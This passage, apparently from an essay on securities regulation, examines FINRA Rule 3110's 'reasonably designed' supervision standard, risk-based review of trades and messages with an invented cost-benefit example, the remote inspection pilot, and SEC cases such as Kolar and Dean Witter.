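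The ballot notice, the NASD's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (1988), described the new text as substantially similar to the February draft. It did not include the new standard among the seven changes it listed as most significant, though it did include the use of supervisors' titles instead of their names. The NASD gave no reason for the new standard, but the drafters seem to have softened absolute requirements throughout the text. "Assurance" that supervisors were qualified had become "reasonable efforts to determine" that they were, and an annual inspection to "ensure compliance" had become a review reasonably designed to assist in achieving it. The timing suggests that firms had objected to promising results they could not control. The members approved the text, the SEC approved it on October 13, 1988, and it took effect the following year.

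Under the changed standard, a firm can do everything its regulator requires and still employ someone who breaks the law. To show a breach, the regulator has to find a flaw in how the firm designed, maintained or implemented its system. In return for this gentler standard, firms accepted much more detailed requirements for what a system must contain.

Some of the older language survived. When NASD (1988) announced the SEC's approval, it still described the annual review as a way "to ensure compliance", and FINRA's notes to Rule 3110 require supervision at remote locations to be good enough "to ensure compliance". The phrase can hardly mean a guarantee, since the rule itself does not require one, but a firm with many small offices can expect others to cite it.

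### The NASD's explanation of the phrase

NASD (1999) gave the fullest explanation eleven years later in Notice to Members 99-45, written with smaller firms particularly in mind. It said the standard "recognizes that a supervisory system cannot guarantee firm-wide compliance", but that a system must be "a product of sound thinking and within the bounds of common sense", given the features of the firm's business. The NASD admitted that it was difficult to be more specific, because what is reasonable depends on the facts.

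The NASD distinguished compliance guidelines, which set out the rules salesmen must follow, from supervisory procedures, which set out how a supervisor finds out whether they are following them. Its example was options trading, which is too risky for many customers. A guideline might list what a salesman must learn about a customer before recommending an options trade. The procedure would require the supervisor to check the account form for the customer's income, net worth and trading experience, and would explain what to do if the trade was unsuitable. In Tucson, a guideline forbids Keane to churn, while a procedure specifies which report Ruiz must read and how often, whom to call and what to write down.

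"Sound thinking" also implies that someone has thought about the system's design. The NASD expected a firm to consider what it sells, to whom, from where and under which rules before deciding who would supervise what. It warned that the notice was not a checklist and that a firm could include every required element and still fall short. A firm may use a system that someone else designed, such as the software the NASD mentioned for detecting excessive trading, but it must determine for itself that the system is current and reasonably designed. This may include monitoring the software to make sure it works.

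Supervisors must have real authority as well as a title. The firm would be in breach if it made Ruiz responsible for Keane but would not let her see his customers' account documents, or would not let her discipline him or watch him more closely. She need not have the power to fire him. Passing the licensing exam does not necessarily make a supervisor qualified, and the firm must look into signs that a supervisor is struggling with the job.

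A firm still has to guess how much supervision is enough. The managing partner at Sutro would have known from "common sense" that he needed a way to find out whether his salesmen were obeying his ban on improper loans, but not how often to check. A more exact rule would have its own problems. The NASD's experience before 1965 suggests that firms and regulators would end up arguing about initials, and a fixed number of checks that suited a firm with three employees would be absurd for one with six thousand.

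### What moves the standard

FINRA lists the main factors a firm must take into account, including its size and structure, the scope of its business, the number and location of its offices, the complexity of its products, the volume of business, the number of people at each location, their disciplinary history, and any red flags. The NASD had also mentioned the type of customer and the experience of the staff. Neither assigned weights to these factors, so they serve more as reasons for closer or lighter supervision than as a formula.

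Small size can excuse a firm from requirements it plainly cannot meet. Somebody who runs a one-person firm has nobody to report to, so FINRA accepts self-supervision if the firm documents why it is unavoidable and how the arrangement otherwise satisfies the rule. Larger firms generally must do more because, as the SEC explained in *Rollins*, the people at the top can't see most of what goes on.

Some of the most specific rulings concern where representatives work. In *Royal Alliance* (1997), the SEC had "grave doubts" that one pre-announced inspection a year would necessarily be enough for firms made up of small offices with only one or two representatives. In *NYLIFE Securities* (1998), the firm had not made a surprise inspection of one representative in seven years. The SEC found this inadequate, especially because about half of the firm's roughly 6,300 representatives worked in outlying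 offices of fewer than five people. A representative who works alone has no colleagues nearby to notice forged signatures, and a week's notice is enough time to clean up the files. The two cases don't establish how many surprise inspections are enough, but they make it hard for a firm with small, scattered offices to defend having none.

FINRA is similarly wary of putting one principal in charge of two supervisory offices, and it presumes that a firm will not do so. A firm that does must consider how far apart the offices are, whether the principal has time to supervise both, and whether the principal also sells to customers, a concern the Special Study raised about managers in 1963.

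An employee's past can raise the standard for that employee alone. If customers at Keane's last firm had accused him of churning, the monthly report might be enough for the other eleven salesmen in Tucson but not for him. What the firm learns later has the same effect. The NASD said that a firm's procedures are not reasonably designed unless the firm has someone examine an account when trading rises above the customer's normal level.

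A system can also become unreasonable if it stays the same when the firm starts a new business or the law changes. The NASD allowed firms a reasonable time to update the manual, depending on the change. Firms had to add a new rule on something they did every day to their procedures before the rule took effect, while a change of job title could wait. FINRA requires firms to make such amendments "promptly". Firms must also test their own systems. The NASD's *Notice to Members 04-71* (2004) announced a duty to "test and verify" the procedures, and FINRA Rules 3120 and 3130 now require annual reporting on the tests and an annual certification by the chief executive.

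### Three ways to fail

A firm might have no procedure for a risk it knows about. If the manual in Tucson covered churning but not salesmen diverting customers' checks, the gap would matter under the statute only if Keane or someone else stole a check. Under Rule 3110, the firm would be in breach as soon as it should have filled the gap. Under the NASD's 1999 notice, a principal who found that the procedures left out one of the firm's businesses had to correct this or recommend that senior management do so.

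Other firms have a procedure that nobody could follow. Suppose Ruiz's manual said only that "branch managers shall review accounts for excessive trading". She would not know which accounts to review, how often, how much trading was excessive, or what to do about it. The NASD treated procedures as unreasonable if they only recited the rules or left out what the firm would do when it found a problem. It accepted instructions to initial order tickets or fill in a review log, because these at least tell the supervisor what to do and leave a record. Vague procedures are also unfair to the supervisor. Ruiz's duties under the second clause of the statutory defense come from the manual, so if the manual is vague, the SEC has more freedom to decide afterwards what she should have done.

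A firm may also have a good procedure that nobody carries out. FINRA requires firms to "enforce" their written procedures, so a sound manual is not a defense if the calls stopped in June. One late call in Tucson probably would not count as failing to enforce the procedure, but several months without any calls would.

This failure is often the easiest to prove, because the firm has already written down what it thought necessary. That gives firms a reason to promise as little as possible, and a cautious lawyer might well advise Ruiz's employer to require calls "where appropriate" instead of every month. The reasonable-design requirement limits this tactic, because a procedure that is too modest or vague can itself be a breach. Still, a firm that sets a high standard and sometimes misses it may be easier to charge than one that set a lower standard, even if the first firm's customers are safer.

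### The same phrase in other rules

Congress used nearly the same words in 1988, the year the NASD adopted them. Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act, which Catalano quotes in full, requires every registered broker-dealer to adopt and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information, and those policies must be "reasonably designed" for the purpose. The statute itself requires the design to take account of the kind of business the firm does. A firm that advises on mergers needs strict barriers between its advisers and its traders, while a small firm that sells only mutual funds may need very little.

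Section 15(g) plainly creates a duty, and Catalano uses it to argue that the supervision clause, Section 15(b)(4)(E), does not. The House committee's report on the 1988 law called Section 15(g)'s requirement "a significant change" because no earlier statute had required securities firms to adopt procedures against insider trading. The supervision clause had been in force for twenty-four years by then, so the committee's description would be odd if the clause already imposed a general duty to supervise. However, a general duty to supervise is not quite the same as a duty to write procedures on one subject.

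The SEC uses the phrase in several of its own rules, including Rule 15c3-5, which covers firms that give customers direct access to the markets. For investment advisers, the main one is Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule of 2003. According to Catalano, it requires registered advisers to carry out written policies that are reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act and the SEC's rules under it. An adviser without such policies breaks the rule even if it has broken no other, so, like Ruiz's firm under Rule 3110, it can be in breach before any client loses money.

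## How the standard allows a firm to review less than everything

When the NASD moved to the "reasonably designed" standard in 1988, it kept its requirement that a registered principal review and endorse all of a firm's transactions. That requirement stayed in the rulebook until 2014. The manager of a large branch could meet it only by reviewing each trade for a few seconds.

FINRA's *Consolidated Supervision Rules* (2014), usually known as Regulatory Notice 14-10, announced a different approach that allows risk-based review. The main text of Rule 3110 changed little and still requires a firm's procedures to provide for a registered principal to review "all transactions" in its securities and investment banking business and to leave written evidence of the review. But the rule also includes supplementary material, a set of numbered notes. Note .05 lets firms use risk-based review for transactions,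 and note .06 does much the same for letters, e-mail and other messages.

FINRA defines a risk-based method as one a firm uses "to identify and prioritize for review those areas that pose the greatest risk" of violations. A firm with a reasonably designed risk-based system does not have to do "detailed reviews of each transaction". The system must give the firm enough information to focus on the areas with "the greatest numbers and risks of violation", which seems to mean that both frequency and seriousness count.

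The main text still covers all transactions, so the natural reading of "detailed" is that every trade gets some kind of check and the firm chooses which ones get a close look. Ruiz's firm could replace her morning read through every Tucson trade with a program that sorts the trades overnight and gives her the twenty that look oddest. It could not stop checking mutual fund trades altogether because they seemed dull, since it would then have no information about whether they were still safe to ignore.

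### What a firm must still look for

FINRA requires firms to review certain messages even when the risk is low. A firm must review its written correspondence with outsiders to find customer complaints, instructions, and money or securities. It must also review both external and internal messages to find any on subjects that other rules require someone to review. FINRA gives the example of messages about the contents of a research report that staff outside the research department send to it. These messages need review because bankers who want a company's business have a motive to pressure the analyst who rates its shares.

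Beyond that core, the firm decides how much more to read based on risk, and it need not read every internal message. If it publishes no research, it need not search for messages about research, as long as its procedures note this. But a firm can't find the complaints in a day's mail without going through all of it, so in practice the core requires at least a quick check of everything.

Some events also require individual attention. The firm must capture, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint, but this doesn't apply to oral complaints because FINRA considers them too hard to capture and assess. The firm's procedures must also include a way to confirm or follow up with the customer on each change to their address or other details. FINRA is more flexible about instructions to send a customer's money elsewhere, and lets the firm use "reasonable risk-based criteria" to decide whether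 an instruction is genuine. The stricter rule for addresses matters because if Keane could redirect the teacher's statements to a post office box, her daughter would never read them, and he could go on churning the account for years.

Firms may soon no longer have to check all of their advertising. A principal currently has to approve most communications with retail customers before the firm uses them. In July 2026 FINRA asked for comments on a plan to let firms decide by risk which ones need advance approval. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) ranks the plan among the most significant changes to the review of firms' communications in over a decade. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based*, FINRA said that advance approval is hard to manage with fast-moving social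 media and large volumes of AI-generated content. Firms might still require it for complex products and for paid "finfluencers", who promote investments online. FINRA plans to send the proposal to the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, according to its October 2026 agenda.

### Who does the review, and what record it leaves

A registered principal is responsible for reviewing both transactions and messages. The principal may delegate some of the message review to unlicensed people, but must take reasonable steps to see that they do it properly.

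If software selects the transactions for closer review, a principal must review the parameters that determine what it selects and document that review in writing. The principal is also responsible for any deficiency in the criteria that keeps the system from being reasonably designed. Under the present rules, whoever approved a threshold like the $500 in monthly commissions that the Special Study criticized would have to defend it. A badly chosen threshold is a more serious mistake than initialing one bad trade, because it misses every trade below it until somebody changes it.

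The record of a message review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and anything the firm did about a significant problem, and "[m]erely opening" a message does not count as review. Firms may screen e-mail for suspicious words if they understand what such tools miss. For messages that the software does not select, the firm can meet the requirement if the system makes an electronic record that it checked them. If the teacher's daughter later produces an e-mail in which Keane coached her mother, an investigator can find out from that record whether the software checked the message and passed it, which would point to poor criteria, or never received it, which would point to a broken connection.

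A firm that does not review all correspondence before it goes out must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that they comply. It also needs a plan for handling the items its software selects. In its rules on insider trading, FINRA allows a firm to concentrate on the riskiest departments and does not expect a full investigation of every trade on an exception report (a list of unusual items). But a firm that uses such reports should have written criteria for deciding which trades need more work, and it must promptly investigate any trade it identifies as a potential violation.

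### When a review is worth its cost

FINRA's definition helps a firm put its work in order of risk, but it does not tell the firm how far down the list to go. A simple cost-benefit rule gives a stopping point. Review an item when:

**probability of a violation × harm it would cause × chance that review catches it > cost of the review**

The harm has to include what customers would lose. A firm that counted only its own likely fines would review too little, because it pays for the reviews and its customers bear most of the losses.

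This is close to the negligence test Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, and concluded that the owner should have had someone there during daylight working hours. The comparison suits the supervision charge, which also depends on reasonable care. Supervision also needs the term for the chance of catching the violation, because reviewing a dangerous item does no good if the reviewer would miss the problem.

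The phrase "insofar as practicable" in the statutory defense might require more than Hand's test. In ordinary speech, a precaution is practicable if someone can manage it, even if it costs more than it saves. The Supreme Court read a similar word this way in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), holding that a workplace-safety law requiring protection "to the extent feasible" did not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits. If a judge read the defense like that, a profitable firm might have to review items of almost no risk because it could afford to. I don't expect that reading to prevail, because the defense also uses the word "reasonably" and FINRA has expressly released firms from detailed review of everything. Still, Rule 3110 contains no cost-benefit formula, so a regulator could reject a firm's argument that relying on one was reasonable.

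### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm's software sorts 2,000 trades and messages a day into three groups. Reviewing one item costs $25 in staff time. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the violations among the items they review, early enough to prevent the harm. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Items a day | Chance of a violation | Harm per violation | Harm prevented by one review | Cost of reviewing the group | Harm prevented in the group |
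|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 2% | $50,000 | $800 | $2,500 | $80,000 |
| Medium risk | 400 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $40 | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Low risk | 1,500 | 0.05% | $2,000 | $0.80 | $37,500 | $1,200 |

A high-risk item has a 2 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm, so its expected harm is $1,000. A review prevents 80 percent of that, or $800. The same calculation gives $40 for a medium-risk item and 80 cents for a low-risk one. The firm should therefore review the high-risk and medium-risk items, which costs $12,500 a day and prevents $96,000 of expected harm. Reviewing the low-risk items as well would quadruple the cost and prevent another $1,200.

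The firm has to do this comparison group by group. Reviewing all 2,000 items would cost $50,000 and prevent $97,200 in losses, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the first 500 items. A manager who compared only the totals would miss this and might think that full review paid for itself.

Full review could make customers worse off if the firm did not hire more people. The same $12,500 would have to cover 2,000 items, so it would pay for only a quarter of the time on each. If hurried reviewers caught half of the violations instead of 80 percent, they would prevent about $61,000 of harm a day, compared with the $96,000 they prevented by concentrating on 500 items.

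Most of the remaining harm comes from what the reviewers miss in the first two groups, about $24,000 a day, compared with $1,500 from the 1,500 skipped items. Raising the catch rate in those two groups from 80 to 90 percent would prevent another $12,000 a day, ten times as much as reviewing the whole low-risk group would. A firm with extra money would do better to spend it on training its reviewers than on reviewing more items.

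At these rates, the low-risk group still produces about 190 violations a year, costing customers roughly $375,000, and the firm can work this out in advance. A system can be reasonably designed without preventing such losses, though the firm may still have to pay for them as the salesman's employer.

The calculation also depends on what the firm counts as an item. Churning consists of many trades that may each look harmless, so someone who reviewed every trade separately could miss it. The monthly commission report in Tucson works better because each item in it is an account.

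### The low rate is an assumption

The argument for skipping 1,500 items a day depends on the 0.05 percent figure, and the firm may have little evidence for it. Its records of past violations come largely from items that somebody reviewed. If nobody reviews the low-risk group, the firm will find almost no violations there, and after a few years the group's record will look excellent.

A low-risk review breaks even when the rate is about 1.6 percent, because 1.6 percent of $2,000, multiplied by 80 percent, is roughly $25. The firm therefore needs good evidence only that the true rate is below 1.6 percent, not that it is as low as 0.05 percent.

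Suppose the firm picks sixty low-risk items at random, examines them thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of problems were 5 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding all sixty clean. So the firm can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 5 percent. At 5 percent, each review would prevent $80 of harm and the firm should review the whole group. Sixty clean reviews therefore do not justify skipping the rest.

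Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which estimates the limit by dividing three by the number of clean reviews. Sixty clean reviews give a limit of 5 percent. To lower it to 1.6 percent, the firm needs about 190 clean reviews, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 80 percent of violations, as they do elsewhere in the example, the firm needs about 240, because some of the clean results will be wrong. Those 240 reviews cost $6,000, less than a sixth of the cost of reviewing the whole group for one day. If one violation turned up, the firm would need about 300 reviews to support the same conclusion, assuming perfect reviewers.

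The figure for harm is also an assumption, and sampling is much less useful for checking it. If one low-risk item in 10,000 conceals a fraud that will cost a customer $1 million, that alone makes each review worth $80, yet a sample of 240 would almost certainly miss it. The firm needs some other reason to believe that large losses cannot occur in the group. For instance, it could admit only trades below a certain size, or automatically move any item that sends money to a third party into a higher-risk group.

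### Why some of the checks must be random

The firm must choose the sample at random. If Ruiz picked the low-risk trades that looked strangest to her, she might catch more violations, but she couldn't use the results to estimate the violation rate among all low-risk trades. If she took the first ten on each morning's list, the salesmen would eventually notice the pattern.

A single sample is also not enough, because people adapt to the review criteria. If Keane learned that the software skips trades below $5,000, he could keep every trade under that amount, and the low-risk group would become more dangerous because the firm had stopped reviewing it. FINRA allows firms to show their monitoring settings only to supervisors, which makes this harder, but salesmen can still learn a lot by noticing which trades prompt questions. Random checks are harder to get around, and a salesman who knows that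 any trade might be checked has some reason to behave.

In the example, twelve random reviews a day would cost $300 and add up to 240 in a month of twenty trading days. If the violation rate in the low-risk group jumped to 3 percent, these reviews would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation within ten trading days. That is slow, since customers would lose $90,000 a day in the meantime. But without random checks, the firm might learn of the change only when customers complained.

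Note .05 does not expressly require random checks of low-risk transactions, but other parts of the rules suggest that a firm should do them. It is difficult to see how a firm could carry out the testing that Rule 3120 requires without ever looking at the transactions its criteria leave out of review. FINRA also presumes that a firm will inspect even a small non-branch location at least every three years, whether or not there are red flags. Spot checks are an old practice, and the SEC ruled on them in *Paine, Webber* in 1969.

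### Remote inspections

Office inspections are a current example of supervision that varies with assessed risk, and they show how hard it is to judge whether a lighter check works. Firms must inspect their supervisory offices every year and other branches at least every three years. FINRA had interpreted this to require visits in person. During the COVID pandemic it let firms inspect remotely, and in November 2023 the SEC approved a three-year pilot program to continue the practice under tighter conditions.

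The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Supplementary Material .18* (2023) describes those conditions. Before inspecting an office remotely, a firm must assess that office's risks and document the assessment. It must consider factors such as customer complaints, the complexity of the products sold, whether the customers include vulnerable adults, and whether staff have ignored the firm's procedures before. Firms should visit high-risk offices in person, sometimes unannounced.

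Some exclusions apply whatever the firm's own assessment shows, which limits how far a firm can rely on too low an estimate of its own risk. A firm cannot take part if it joined FINRA within the past year or if, within the past three years, the SEC or FINRA found that it had broken the inspection rule. It also cannot remotely inspect an office that handles customers' money or securities, or one where someone is under mandatory heightened supervision, the closer watch that regulators can require for brokers with troubling records.

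The results sound mixed. Financial Planning's *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* reported figures from Patricia Ledesma Liebana, a senior economist at FINRA. About 970 firms took part, just over 30 percent of the industry. More than 20 percent of remote inspections produced a finding (an issue that might need further investigation), compared with more than 40 percent of in-person inspections. Inspections of either kind that produced any findings typically produced two or three. Liebana said both kinds were equally able to uncover significant problems, and she took "some comfort that remote inspections don't have any blind spots".

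I think this is too optimistic. The rate of findings depends on how many offices have problems and how many of those problems inspectors catch. If a quarter of the remotely inspected offices had problems and inspectors caught 80 percent of them, 20 percent of inspections would produce a finding. The result would be the same if 40 percent had problems and inspectors caught half. The first explanation is plausible, because firms used remote inspections mostly for people's homes and the program kept many riskier offices out. But the overall figures do not rule out the second. The similar number of findings per inspection does not rule it out either, because it leaves out every inspection that found nothing, including any that missed problems.

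The earlier evidence has a similar weakness. FINRA told the SEC that the rates of findings from remote and on-site inspections during the pandemic had not differed materially. This is more encouraging than the gap in the pilot, but it would show the two methods work equally well only if firms had used them on similar offices.

Critics of remote inspections worry most about places where nobody else is around to notice misconduct. Michael Bixby told ThinkAdvisor in *FINRA Files to Make Remote Inspections Permanent* (2026) that the change "creates a huge gap in supervision", especially for agents in small remote offices. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, raises similar objections in *Remote FINRA Inspections Raise Misconduct Risk*. The SEC had the same concern in *NYLIFE*. However, firms now have far more locations to inspect because so many people work from home, and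 traveling to home offices leaves less time for inspecting riskier ones.

In June 2026, FINRA's board approved making the program permanent, and FINRA (2026) also announced a proposal to lengthen the presumed three-year cycle for locations that are not branches. This would reduce how often a firm checks the places it considers safest, so errors in its risk assessments could last longer. Both changes need to go through the SEC. In October, FINRA planned to file the remote inspection proposal before the end of the year, but it was not yet in FINRA's *Rule Filings* in late November. The pilot runs until June 30, 2027, which leaves time for a better test. Firms could randomly choose some of the homes they have inspected remotely and send someone to visit them soon afterwards. If the visitors found little that the remote inspectors had missed, Liebana's confidence would be much better supported.

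## How regulators judge supervision after a violation

A firm has to decide which offices to visit and which trades to examine without knowing where fraud will occur. The SEC usually judges those decisions years later, after the fraud has been found. Congress tried to protect supervisors from hindsight by asking what a firm's procedures "would reasonably be expected" to do, but someone still has to apply that test after customers have lost money.

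In contested cases, decision-makers tend to ask, in roughly this order, what procedures the firm had and whether they addressed this kind of violation, whether people carried them out, what red flags reached the supervisor, and what the supervisor did next. Good answers to the early questions do not settle the later ones. Ruiz's firm in Tucson could produce a sound manual and a clean audit, but if the teacher's daughter had called Ruiz in April, the case would be mostly about what Ruiz did after the call.

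A supervisor also cannot offset a failure in one area with good work elsewhere. In a 1994 case against a branch manager named O'Neal, the SEC said the test was whether his supervision was reasonably designed to prevent the violations at issue, not whether his other work "somehow earned him a hypothetical passing grade".

### Spot checks in Cleveland

The *Paine, Webber* case of 1969 was an early test of the 1964 law. In 1962 and 1963, a salesman in the firm's Cleveland office induced customers to trade excessively by misleading them about another client's investments. A hearing examiner, the forerunner of today's administrative law judge, recommended dropping the charges against the firm and its office manager. The examiner considered the firm's system "reasonably acceptable" and found that the manager had been negligent in applying it, but saw no proof that a careful manager would have caught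 the salesman.

The Commission rejected both conclusions. According to Catalano, it said the procedures "left important gaps" and that the manager and the firm had not reasonably carried out their duties. The office had relied on spot checks covering about two-thirds of accounts, which the Commission found inadequate. It also rejected the argument about causation.

The fraction of accounts checked is, by itself, little evidence of whether the checks were adequate. Checking two-thirds can still miss the worst accounts if nobody looks closely at the ones that trade most. The firm in the last section's example randomly sampled a far smaller fraction, but that worked because it also examined every high-risk item closely.

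### A tip, a denial and a tax return

On Friday, August 14, 1992, George Kolar, who oversaw four Dean Witter Reynolds branches around Detroit, took a call from Michael Czerny, who sold insurance products to the firm's customers. Czerny said that Dean Turner, a salesman in the Troy branch, was "selling away", meaning he was being paid to sell investments outside the firm. The investments were promissory notes issued by an equipment-leasing company. Czerny named three customers who had bought them and said he had a tax form showing that the company's parent had paid Turner $57,000 in 1991.

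Kolar took this seriously and told his superior in Chicago, Thomas O'Neil. O'Neil spoke to one of the firm's lawyers, then told Kolar to interview Turner and look at his tax return. Kolar and the manager of the Troy branch did so the following Tuesday. Turner said he had only invested in the notes himself, and that some members of his country club had too. The managers looked at the return he brought and thought it showed the $57,000 as dividends or interest. They did not ask him about the three customers or copy the return. They told O'Neil that the allegations were unfounded, and all three agreed to drop the matter.

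Turner kept selling the notes for nearly three years. The leasing company became a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and customers lost between $10 million and $14 million. Turner's accountant later produced his own copy of the 1991 return, which listed $34,282 in wages from the parent company and $57,934 in business income. So either Turner had altered the version he showed the managers or they had misread it.

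In the SEC's initial decision, *In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (1999), Judge James Kelly listed five steps Kolar could have taken after the interview, all of which the judge considered quick and inexpensive. He could have checked the annual forms on which Turner had to disclose outside investments, asked the SEC whether the notes were registered, had someone interview Turner's sales assistant, had the three customers' files pulled, or called Czerny back. The forms alone would have revealed that Turner had not properly disclosed his own investment in the notes.

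In the SEC's *In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (2002), Kolar argued that selling away broke the firm's rules but did not in itself violate the securities laws, so Czerny's tip had not warned him of a violation. The Commission replied that a supervisor must act decisively on any sign of irregularity, whether or not it is a violation. Turner's frauds came out of the same sales that Czerny had reported. Kolar also said he had done what his superior and the firm's lawyer told him. But O'Neil had relied on Kolar's judgment, and the Commission thought it very unlikely that O'Neil would have refused a request to keep investigating.

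The SEC's judge, Judge Kelly, and the Commission both denied Kolar the statutory defense, but for different reasons. The SEC's staff had not challenged Dean Witter's procedures, which included reading salesmen's mail and requiring questionnaires about their outside activities. Judge Kelly therefore relied on the second part of the defense and found that Kolar had not reasonably carried out his own duty to oversee the Troy manager. The Commission relied mainly on the first part. It said that once Kolar had a detailed allegation, he could not keep trusting routine measures, because they had already failed if Czerny was right.

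The Commission's reasoning narrows the defense considerably. The statutory test is what people could reasonably expect of the procedures, and the Commission applied it again as of the day the tip arrived. A firm whose procedures are sound in ordinary circumstances can still lose the defense if it has no good way to respond to a credible allegation. Under *Kolar*, Ruiz would have to follow up on a tip about fraud even if the tip gave her no reason to think that anyone was ignoring the procedures.

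The result holds even if Kolar could not have known how large the losses would become. Suppose he had thought Czerny had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, guessed that future sales might cost customers $300,000, and expected the five checks to expose the truth half the time. The checks would still have prevented $15,000 of harm on average, and they would have taken a few hours.

The Commission suspended Kolar from supervisory work for six months and fined him $20,000.

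### The same firm wins

Fifteen months after the initial decision against Kolar, another SEC judge cleared Dean Witter in a case from Hayward, California. The SEC's *Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceeding Instituted Against Dean Witter Reynolds Inc* (1998) had accused broker Michael Oberholzer of defrauding four retired customers of $320,000. It charged the firm and two successive branch managers, Henry Auwinger and Dennis Peterson, with failing to supervise him. Auwinger settled before the hearing.

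The SEC's *In the Matter of Dean Witter Reynolds Inc* (2001) describes a layered system in which a computer picked out accounts each month using sixteen measures of trading activity. Analysts in the compliance department reviewed those accounts and sent questions to the branch manager, who had to investigate and reply. If the manager did not reply, or replied inadequately, the analysts took the matter to regional management.

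The computer worked, and in August 1993 an analyst asked Auwinger about Pearl Huey, a 76-year-old retired doctor whose account had seventy trades since January and a loan balance of about $86,000. Auwinger telephoned Huey for five or ten minutes. He said she told him that she enjoyed trading and could afford to lose money. He wrote back to the analyst that he would try to reduce her borrowing and trading, and the analyst was satisfied. The judge later found that Oberholzer had churned her account.

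The SEC's expert, Norman Padgett, said the firm could have briefed new managers on salesmen with poor compliance histories, verified changes to customers' recorded goals, and programmed its computer to look for accounts with too much money in one stock. The firm's witnesses knew of no firm that did these things in the early 1990s. Judge Robert Mahony dismissed the proposals as speculation offered "in hindsight". Padgett had also conceded that the existing system gave Auwinger enough information to catch Oberholzer, which suggested that the fault lay with the manager rather than the system. Mahony accepted the firm's defense.

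Peterson took over the branch in September 1994. When the compliance department first asked about one of the accounts, he passed on Oberholzer's explanation but admitted that he had not been there long enough to form his own view. In December an analyst took the matter to Peterson's superiors, and a regional manager told Peterson to investigate. He reviewed the accounts, spoke to customers and to Auwinger, and in January barred Oberholzer from recommending further purchases in them. After three more purchases went through, he tightened the restrictions. The judge held that the charge failed because no violation had occurred during Peterson's tenure. The judge added that Peterson would have qualified for the defense even if one had.

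One weakness in the firm's victory is that its analysts relied on Huey's later account forms, which listed "trading profits" as her top goal, although her first forms had listed income first. Oberholzer's side of the business supplied much of the later information, and the judge declined to treat the later forms as the best evidence of what the customers wanted. The earlier forms were in the firm's own files, so an analyst could have noticed the change without a new procedure or hindsight.

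The judge also gave a lot of weight to what other firms did. Industry practice is useful evidence of what was practicable, but deferring to it protects firms when the whole industry is lax. Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most of their competitors did not carry them either.

### Whose word a supervisor may take

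In both Dean Witter cases someone accepted a reassuring answer that was wrong, and the cases differed mainly in who gave it. The compliance analysts relied on a branch manager, who was licensed, could question the customers and could lose his career if he supervised badly. Kolar relied on Turner, who expected to lose his job if he told the truth. The Commission also refused to let Kolar rely on a document that Turner had supplied, so checking a salesman's word generally means finding evidence he does not control, such as the firm's records or a call to the customer.

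The analysts had no specific accusation either, and nobody had complained. They had unusual trading figures, which can have innocent explanations. Judge Mahony thought two questions from the compliance department were not enough to stop Peterson from believing Oberholzer. Czerny's call to Kolar included names, an amount and the promise of a document, and a general denial does less to answer a warning that specific.

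A visible response is not enough if the supervisor leaves the main question unanswered. Kolar acted within two working days and consulted his superior, but he never found out whether the three customers had bought notes from Turner. Peterson's inquiry was imperfect too. Padgett thought Peterson should have asked the customers harder questions about losses and commissions. But he also restricted the accounts, so the customers had some protection if his conclusions were wrong.

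In other cases, regulators faulted supervisors for ignoring warning signs. In *Sharon M. Graham and Stephen C. Voss v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2000), a customer who was short of money traded with himself through accounts at several brokerages so that he could collect the proceeds of a sale days before paying for the matching purchase. According to *Broker and Supervisor Liable for Customer Conduct*, his representative and her supervisors were able to work out the scheme over time. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's finding against Voss, who owned and ran the representative's firm. In the SEC's *In the Matter of James J. Pasztor* (1999), a branch manager received a three-month suspension from supervisory work after a representative helped a customer manipulate a stock.

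Clear delegation helps senior people defend themselves against a charge of failing to supervise. In 2015 an SEC judge cleared Charles Yancey, the head of Penson Financial Services, a firm that settled trades for other brokers. The SEC had charged him with failing to supervise two colleagues over late deliveries of securities. The judge accepted that another executive was responsible for one of them and found that Yancey had not ignored any red flags about the other. In Kolar's case, nobody had written down who would finish the investigation. Kolar blamed O'Neil for not ordering more investigation and said that interviewing the sales assistant was the Troy manager's job, but the Commission held Kolar responsible because he had led the investigation.

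A supervisor with an assigned duty has a harder time establishing the defense. In its 2014 *Bloomfield* opinion, the Commission denied it to Robert Gorgia, the compliance chief of a firm whose brokers had sold large quantities of unregistered penny stocks for customers.

These decisions do not require perfect supervision. A 1991 case, *Huff*, established that a supervisor need not be a model one. Two commissioners voted to clear a compliance official because he had supervised reasonably, and two others because he was not the wrongdoer's supervisor. In a separate opinion in 1999, SEC commissioner Laura Unger warned against "mistaking the cleverness of a wrongdoer" for a supervisor's failure.

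### When the underlying rule is unclear

Kevin Upton was the chief financial officer of a brokerage that processed trades for over a hundred other firms. An SEC rule required the firm to keep money in a special bank account to protect customers, and to calculate the necessary amount once a week. Loans secured by customers' securities increased that amount. In 58 of 60 weeks from April 1988, the firm's money managers paid down such loans just before the calculation, replaced them with unsecured loans, and switched back on the next business day. This reduced the required deposit by as much as $40 million.

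*Kevin Upton v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1996) concerned a firm whose practice complied with the literal terms of an SEC rule. The SEC found that the practice was an evasion and censured Upton for failing to discover and stop it. The Second Circuit agreed that the SEC could interpret its rule broadly enough to cover the practice, but it threw out the censure because Upton had not had fair notice that the practice might be illegal.

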